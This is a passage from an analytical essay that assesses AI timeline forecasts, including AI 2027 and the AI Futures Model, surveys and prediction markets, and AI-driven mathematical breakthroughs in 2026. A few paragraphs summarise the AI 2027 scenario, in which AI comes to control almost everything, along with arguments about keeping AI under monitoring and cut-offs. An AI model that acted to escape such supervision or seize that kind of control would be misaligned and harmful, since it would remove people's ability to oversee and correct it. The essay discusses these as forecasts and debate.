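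- A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data. Each had three adjustable parameters and both fitted about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other reached only a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, admitted that the graph was misleading and dropped one of their arguments for the faster trend. They did not accept the broader charge, arguing that a forecast has to include important factors even when no data exist to estimate them, and that theirs was the least bad model available. They also thought the case for ever-quicker doublings was strongest at very long horizons, since extending the horizon from 100 years to 1,000 is probably easier than extending it from one day to ten. Lifland's revised model gave a median of 2029 or 2030, depending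 on the method. He and Jurkovic later disclosed a coding error that had made the original median about nine months too early.

Events have since ruled out the original curve, at least with its central settings. By titotal's calculation, Jurkovic's version should have reached a horizon of a month and a half by mid-2026, but the best public models were at only 27 hours that November. Still, titotal's doubts did not imply a late date. Of the six curves titotal drew to show the range of possibilities, the closest to METR's November figure continues the pace of 2024 and 2025. It reaches Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027 and Lifland's in mid-2029.

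### The new model

In December 2025, the team, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced the model with the *AI Futures Model*, which has three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for that work. The second adds research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, and ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. The model also gives dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the team's definition of AGI, which matches the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

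The new model forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did. Most of the change came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and less came from new evidence about AI.

The model still depended heavily on guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it and offers an alternative with eight. Changing one of the 33, which controls whether doublings get easier, could by itself move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

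### Later, then earlier

Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction of doom. They were right that the dates had moved later but wrong about how far. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their mistakes. The newspapers compared 2027, the most likely year in the earlier forecast, with the new model's output at its central settings, or with Kokotajlo's new medians for coding automation and AGI. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo a date from the project's website that used Lifland's settings. These comparisons mixed different people, different milestones, or a mode with a median, so they don't measure how far anyone's forecast moved. On a like-for-like basis, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035.

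The dates then moved earlier. The figures in this table are medians for the Automated Coder. The April figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and the August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
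| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April revision followed faster growth in the time horizons METR measures and Kokotajlo's lower threshold. The uncertainty around the medians is large. In August, Kokotajlo's 80 percent range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The November revision was for a harder milestone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The main cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast.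 They tried several ways of turning this and other evidence into a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's automated share of research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7x figure | February 2027 |

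The agreement counts for less because much of the evidence comes from one company. The last method also relies on settings the forecasters had considered unlikely, since it selects the few runs that match a speed-up of 1.7x by November. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given that speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. The forecasters concluded that the model had been wrong, which is reasonable if METR's estimate is right. But a result near 1.3x, the bottom of METR's range, would have given them much less reason to change the forecast. The team published quickly and acknowledged that the post might contain errors.

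### Extrapolating uplift

In August the team had started using coding uplift to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. An uplift of 1x means AI doesn't help at all, so the method extrapolates the gain, which is uplift minus one. The estimate depends on today's uplift, how long the gain takes to double, and the uplift at which AI would count as an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo's central estimates were 2x, five months and 20x. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. Since 2 to the power of 4.25 is about 19, that takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months at five months each. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The other rows in this table change one or more of his inputs:

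| Uplift in August 2026 | Time for the gain to double | Uplift needed | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 2x | 3.6 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |

The threshold matters little here, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x, the full model's central value, adds less than four months. The doubling time matters much more and is hard to measure. An eight-month doubling time adds over a year.

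Kokotajlo's evidence came mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The team lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually far above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the calculated doubling time is unaffected, but if they exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive, it is too short.

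The lowest starting value comes from a METR study that found uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from this value would delay the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by only two years.

The team also tried a third method, based on AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the central values for all three, and the team admits that it may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its views.

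### How the scenario has scored

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It compares actual figures for measures such as benchmarks, revenue, computing power and uplift with the scenario's path, calculates the pace implied by each, and combines the results. At a pace of 75 percent, the 16 months since the scenario's publication would have covered 12 months of its story, so the world in August 2026 would have matched the scenario's April 2026. Kokotajlo calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 at 60 percent.

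The range is wide because the answer depends on which measures the authors count and how they combine them. They had used a figure of about 65 percent in April, but part of the later rise may reflect a different set of predictions, since they dropped some old ones about benchmarks and computing power. An average can also hide the measure that matters most. In the first grading, uplift had reached only 17 percent of what they had predicted, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction kept the overall figure up. By November the order had reversed, and on their reading of METR's assessment, the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

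The political predictions were less accurate. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of that. They had also expected much more public concern about AI than one survey showed, and better security at AI companies.

### From superintelligence to factories

All these scores and revisions concern the first half of the story, where AI gets better at AI research. The second half describes how quickly the rest of the world changes. In 2028 the superintelligent systems design robots, and the robots build more robots. The American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones where AI can build without the usual red tape, and car factories switch to making robots. By 2030 AI controls almost everything, though some people may still have to formally approve its decisions. Alexander expected people to begin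 colonising space at about the same time. He thought that if AI remained obedient, power would by default pass to a few dozen technology executives and government officials.

In AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments put AI in charge of their economies because each expects to lose to the other if it refuses or waits. Governments have suspended ordinary rules in wartime, and a president who believed the scenario might do so again. But competition with China did not stop California from taking Waymo's cars off its freeways, and many permits come from state and local officials who are not responsible for national defence. The scenario's timetable requires national leaders to accept that waiting means losing, and then to overrule those officials within months.

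The physical build-up also has to be extremely fast. A thousandfold increase in robots is ten doublings, so to happen in two years, each doubling can take only about ten weeks. That includes the time to expand the mines, power stations and chip plants that supply the robot factories. If the number of robots doubled every year, which would still be very fast, the same increase would take ten years.

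The team's forecasting model offers little support for this part of the scenario. It covers research on AI software but leaves out automated hardware research, hardware production and the automation of the wider economy. Lifland allowed for these by judgement because he thought a year might be long enough for them to matter. Even for software, in December 2025 he gave only a 30 percent chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, which is roughly the scenario's pace, and a 60 percent chance of doing so within three years. In August the team slowed the model's fastest runs because the model had left out the time needed to train new AI models with each improvement. Halstead went further, giving a 25 percent probability to unknown steps that would make the move from the Automated Coder to AGI take at least six months.

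Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that superintelligence would bring this much power. As *Lab vs. Life* explains, they separate intelligence from power, the ability to make things happen. People today have nearly the same genes as their distant ancestors but far more control over their surroundings, so the difference must come from something other than raw intelligence. They also expect companies to keep AI under supervision, and list ways to limit what it can do, such as monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

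The comparison with our ancestors shows that intelligence isn't enough on its own, but it is weaker evidence of how long the necessary tools and institutions would take to build. Humans built theirs over thousands of years, without being able to copy themselves or share everything they learned. In the scenario, AI also inherits the existing factories. The argument about supervision is stronger against a scenario set in 2028, because it requires only that enough companies and governments remain cautious for a few years.

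The 2025 model assumed that neither governments nor AI companies would deliberately slow development. In August 2026 the team admitted that it had been inconsistent about this assumption since then, and said that all its dates would from then on assume the fastest technically feasible progress. The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 carries the same condition. In the same post, the team calls for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally across the industry and followed by an international agreement. If that happened, the lack of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

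## What company leaders, researchers and superforecasters predicted

The heads of AI companies usually predict a date for AGI without explaining how they reached it, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues publish their reasoning, so critics can find the step that produces the date. Their AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, which means by spring 2030. However, the three executives mean different things by AGI.

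### Three chief executives and a dissenter

Amodei wrote in an October 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. By January 2026 Amodei was saying that they could be one to two years away, which moved his earliest date to 2027. A later arrival wouldn't disprove "as early as 2026", but Anthropic's forecast to the White House can be checked within months. AI may already fit Amodei's description in mathematics. But METR found this autumn that AI working alone was adding little to the most important parts of model training, so early 2027 looks optimistic for a system that is supposed to outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

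Sam Altman of OpenAI told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The September 2026 date has passed, but OpenAI never specified a test for "intern-level", so outsiders can't say whether it met the goal. In February 2026 Altman said early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

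Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI most strictly, as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He has suggested testing whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could come up with general relativity. In January 2026 he gave such a system a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of the decade. An AI could therefore meet Altman's definition by the date Altman predicted without meeting Hassabis's.

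Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later ran Tesla's AI work, said in October 2025 that agents able to work like employees were about a decade away. He said agents could not yet learn continually or use a computer reliably, and his years on self-driving cars had taught him that each further step in reliability takes about as much work as the one before. Four months later he wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked until December. He had changed his mind about coding, where agents had improved most, but this did not commit him to an earlier date for everything else.

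### Forecasts that have come due

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 prominent predictions it tracks. One came true when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, with 35 points out of 42. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one prediction each from Altman and Amodei.

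In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. When challenged in October, he said the 90 percent figure was already true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. Anthropic's securities filing supports that figure for September 2026, a year after the six-month deadline, and only for Anthropic, which sells the tool in question. The forecast was wrong about the world's code, but it was a much better guide to where programming was heading than most people thought at the time.

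In January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The AI Forecast Ledger counts the forecast as missed, though Altman said only that this might happen.

One correct forecast in five is weak evidence about the average forecast, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. The correct one was about what a model could do in an exam, while three of the four wrong ones were about how much of the world's work AI would do or whether a profession would still be needed.

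Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is kinder to the company leaders in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He thinks they were only a little too optimistic. He writes that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Amodei's code forecast just about fits that rule.

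How reassuring this is depends on why events came later than the leaders predicted. If their predictions are too early by a fixed amount, up to a year, their AGI dates need only a small correction. If they underestimate every wait by a factor of up to three, Altman's January 2025 forecast of four years becomes four to twelve, and AGI arrives between 2029 and 2037. Short-range forecasts can't show which of these explanations is right.

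### Insiders as witnesses

People at the AI companies see unreleased models and internal trends months before anyone else. But they also raise money on their forecasts and own shares whose value depends on those forecasts. Many took the job because they already believed AGI was close, so even honest staff could agree with one another and all be wrong.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that 91 percent of the company's staff and 39 percent of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Part of the difference in the answers about work must come from the jobs themselves, since programming makes up a larger share of the work at Anthropic than in the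 country as a whole.

Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and that this relationship was about the same among staff as among other workers. The staff expect more capable AI than other workers do, but the two groups seem to share a view of how capability affects employment.

A dispute from spring 2026 shows how hard it is to judge insiders' claims. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd preferred Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times, which implied that overall AI progress was only about 1.2 times as fast. Half a year later, METR found that progress had roughly doubled, which gives the insiders some support. But the models had improved in the meantime, so the sceptics may have been right in April.

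Forecasts from people with either inside access or a financial stake, but not both, would be better evidence. An accountant at Anthropic may hold the same kind of shares as a researcher but sees much less of the next model. If researchers' forecasts proved more accurate than accountants', knowledge would probably explain the difference. If both groups were wrong by the same amount in the same direction, belief or self-interest would be the better explanation. METR's staff at Anthropic came close to the opposite case. They had plenty of access and no shares to promote, but the company controlled what they could publish.

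Former employees' forecasts help a little in judging whether financial motives explain the short timelines given by people at AI companies. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and still expects AGI very soon, so he cannot be predicting it to raise money for the company. He may, however, have joined OpenAI because he already expected AGI soon.

Inside knowledge should help most with forecasts for the next year, because the models involved are already in training, and hardly at all with forecasts for 2035. Companies could ask staff for numerical forecasts before each release, seal them, and later publish them next to an outsider's simple extrapolation. If the staff forecasts were more accurate, that would show that insiders know something useful. Interview remarks can't show this, because chief executives choose when to make them and how loosely to word them.

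### Who gets asked, and what

Group forecasts avoid some of these problems, but they depend heavily on the question.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times. For the October 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the response rate was 15 percent, and respondents received different versions of the questions at random.

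In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption", so slow employers and cautious regulators should not have affected the answers. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

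Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so nobody could coherently believe in the 69-year gap between the two forecasts. No researcher had to, because each saw only one version of the question. The occupation version began with particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about a specific job may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Alternatively, the researchers may have shared Narayanan's suspicion that a job is more than a collection of tasks.

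A smaller change to the question also affects the answer. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and others for the chance by a given year. The second format tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* merges the task and occupation versions and reports a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This range represents the researchers' answers more fairly than the single year 2047.

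The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. The founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covered 339 experts. It attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each person's own uncertainty.

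*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey conducted in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as the person. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

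But those medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Treating the medians as one person's forecast, which is only a rough method, gives a 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the chance conditional on arrival before 2100 reaches 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the experts' conditional forecasts of 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. The institute also defined arrival as the moment when more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists, which may be some time after it is built.

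*Introducing LEAP* summarized an earlier LEAP result incorrectly. It reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to rapid progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. A reader pointed out that the panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. A panellist could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid.

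Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast and revise it at any time. About 1,900 people have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which Barnett (2020) wrote. Manifold's prediction market of the same name reproduces the question's criteria, which include a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. The system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic parts, whereas LEAP excludes physical work.

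| Group and date of forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
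| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | One system passes a fixed list of tests, including a robotic one | April 2030 |

The 2030 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because different people made them. Metaculus attracts people who choose to spend their time on such questions and can update their forecasts within hours of news. Their median moved from November 2030 in late October 2026 to April 2030 in early December. Between those dates, and after LEAP's panel had answered, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

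The Metaculus forecast also moved, from April 2030 in February 2025 to October 2033 that autumn. It has now returned to within two weeks of the April 2030 date, after nearly two years of faster progress than most people expected.

Metaculus's forecast for a "weakly general" system, which has an easier list of tests, has moved later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026. By December 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* showed December 2026, and by October 2026 it showed September 2027. AI didn't get worse over this period, but the question requires a single system to pass every test on an old list. Somebody also has to run those tests, so models may be able to pass them well before anyone does.

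The forecasts are also somewhat inconsistent. In October 2026, Metaculus put the first superintelligence about 28 months after the weakly general system, or in January 2030, which was ten months before its date for the general system, which is supposed to be less capable. Different people answered the two questions, and medians need not add up, but a date from such a list is not a date for AGI in any ordinary sense.

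### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd compared forecasts from early 2025 onwards with what had happened by October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, whose panel he joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
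| FrontierMath score | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd, well above every group's average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | About 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
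| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI 2027 was among the most accurate forecasts.

Benchmark scores make these errors look larger than they are, because scores typically follow an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and steep in the middle. Todd admits he hadn't appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Progress is easier to compare in odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed. FrontierMath went from odds of 2 to 3 to odds of almost 16 to 1 in about nine months, so the odds doubled roughly every two months. At that rate, a forecaster who had the curve right but placed it two months late would have predicted 33 percent when the true score was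 50. Such a small timing error can't explain Todd's own miss, because he expected 97 percent in 2030 and the score was nearly there more than three years early.

The largest error was about research mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. A year earlier the median had been 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a prize of $1 million each, though formal validation could take several years. He had given such a solution a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. LEAP's median expert had given a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.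 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict a solution in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Here too, a forecast's accuracy depends on the question's wording. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. It requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Journals take years to publish such proofs, so a forecaster could be roughly right about the question's date despite being badly wrong about when AI would produce the proof.

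Todd had a personal stake in the results. He competed in the contest he was scoring, and the finding that nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow fits his March 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he reports that his own forecasts were too slow as well, and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote the LEAP questions before anyone knew the answers. The bigger concern is that the measures aren't independent. One fast trend in AI raised FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons together, so underestimating all three is closer to one error than to three separate ones.

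Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for benchmarks in 2025 were mostly close. This result and Todd's can both be right, because Epoch AI looked at forecasts for a single year and Todd's worst misses were for the end of 2026. Todd also says his own forecasts improved once he accepted, late in 2025, that the faster trend of the past year or so would last.

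Superforecasters had a better overall record in an older tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the answers 169 people gave in 2022 to 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well. Both groups did worse on AI, especially the superforecasters, who gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the specialists' 8.6 percent.

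Superforecasters seem to have learned from this. In spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Both groups still predicted that at the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of about three and a half hours at that success rate. METR measured Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

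### The forecast that nearly everyone got right

Most of the same forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. He wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

This is weak evidence of skill, because a forecast that next year's economy will look like this year's is right most of the time, whatever the forecaster thinks about AI. It also doesn't help decide between people who expect an explosion in 2029 and people who expect none, since both would have forecast a quiet 2026. AI 2027 has robots transforming the economy from 2028 onwards, and Amodei expected many of the social effects a few years after powerful AI arrives.

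The economic forecasts are better judged by what forecasters would have said if they had known how capable AI would be. A typical panellist in 2025 expected a modest economic effect from a model that could solve perhaps a quarter of FrontierMath. The model that arrived could solve nearly all of it, and the effect was still modest. Anyone who predicted a small effect because they expected weak AI was right by luck. Those who expected both rapid progress and an ordinary economy, as Todd and Narayanan did, deserve more credit. These results suggest that many people overestimate how much economic change a given gain in benchmark scores brings within a year or two, though they don't show what happens over ten years.

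The errors in Todd's table also shrink as the measures get closer to the economy. Forecasters were out by a year or more on the benchmarks and by about half a year on revenue. They underestimated the share of work done with AI's help by less than a third, and they were about right on GDP. People bought and used more AI than forecast, so deployment wasn't slower than expected, but it grew from a small base. The $100 billion in annualised revenue that exceeded the superforecasters' prediction equals about a third of 1 percent of American output, and some of it comes from other countries.

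There is little sign that skill at predicting capability carries over to predicting deployment, though nobody has tested this properly. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well at predicting the 2025 benchmarks. The later group was slightly ahead, by a margin that chance could easily explain. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree mainly about what follows from better benchmark scores, which a good record of predicting the scores can't settle. Predicting a benchmark mostly requires extrapolating a trend and sticking with the result, while predicting deployment requires knowing how long hospitals and licensing offices take to change. Superforecasters' experience with governments might help them more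 with deployment than it did with FrontierMath.

The forecasts of large effects are for later dates. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. LEAP's median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030. The share was 5.7 percent at the end of 2025 and would need to grow only about 26 percent a year to reach that level, so the experts may well prove too cautious again.

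The same panel distinguishes AGI from AI's effects, which company leaders seldom do. In spring 2026 its experts gave, on average, a 70 percent chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity by 2040, but only about a 20 percent chance that AGI would arrive by then. Either they expect AI short of AGI to spread very widely in 14 years, or they chose an unusually demanding definition of AGI.

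The median forecast on Metaculus is that the world economy will be growing 7.4 percent a year five years after AGI. That is more than double the recent rate but below the 10 to 15 percent that Amodei has mentioned. The forecasters also expect only about 40 percent of American adults to have jobs, compared with roughly 60 percent today. Only 35 people forecast growth and 28 forecast employment, so these results are weaker evidence than a large survey would be.

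*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) records predictions by academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about how AI will affect the American economy. As these forecasts fall due, they will provide a better test by showing whether the employees, who have been the most accurate about AI capabilities, are also the most accurate about growth and jobs.

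## Mathematics, where little but intelligence is needed

Forecasters were most wrong about research mathematics, the field where a capable AI faces the fewest obstacles to a finished result. A proof requires no laboratory, permit or customer. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Nearly all the work is thinking, so the fraction that AI can speed up in Amdahl's formula is close to 1. Benjamin Jones expected superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in fields like this, and the results of 2026 are an early test of that prediction.

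### From May to December

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, starts the story in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. It was the first fairly famous problem that a language model had resolved. Larger ones followed:

| Date in 2026 | Result | Who or what did the work |
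|---|---|---|
| May 20 | The unit distance conjecture is false | An OpenAI model |
| August 15 | The Euler equations, for fluids without friction, can break down | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| September 5 | The Navier–Stokes equations, for fluids with friction, can break down | About 10,000 OpenAI agents, directed by staff |
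| October 6 | 706 results, released together | OpenAI's models |
| November 20 | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge and Claude |
| November 24 | Linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false | OpenAI's models |
| December 2 | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is true | Google DeepMind agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano |

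The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. Linear programming means finding the best choice under many simple constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The new algorithm for this takes a number of arithmetic steps that does not depend on how many digits the data have. The Hirsch conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls these the two big open problems in optimisation. Cohen and Lenstra's predictions, from the 1980s, describe the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital reported in December that a computer had checked DeepMind's main theorems.

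People contributed very different amounts. In the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found the part of number theory that resembled it, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs 41 days, from an OpenAI announcement on October 6 to the finished proof on November 16. As recently as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

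Sceptics could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to suit it. That was partly true in September, when OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize problem and then concentrated on the most promising one. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the objection fails for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as the warning sign.

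### Navier–Stokes, from a rumour to a checked proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found out.

On September 1, OpenAI's staff heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training an unusually strong model since August 28, so they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier questions. They gave separate groups of agents the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that would prove smoothness and the versions that would disprove it. Nearly 100 agents then settled one of the easier questions in about 50 hours by showing that the Euler equations can break down without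 any outside force. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result.

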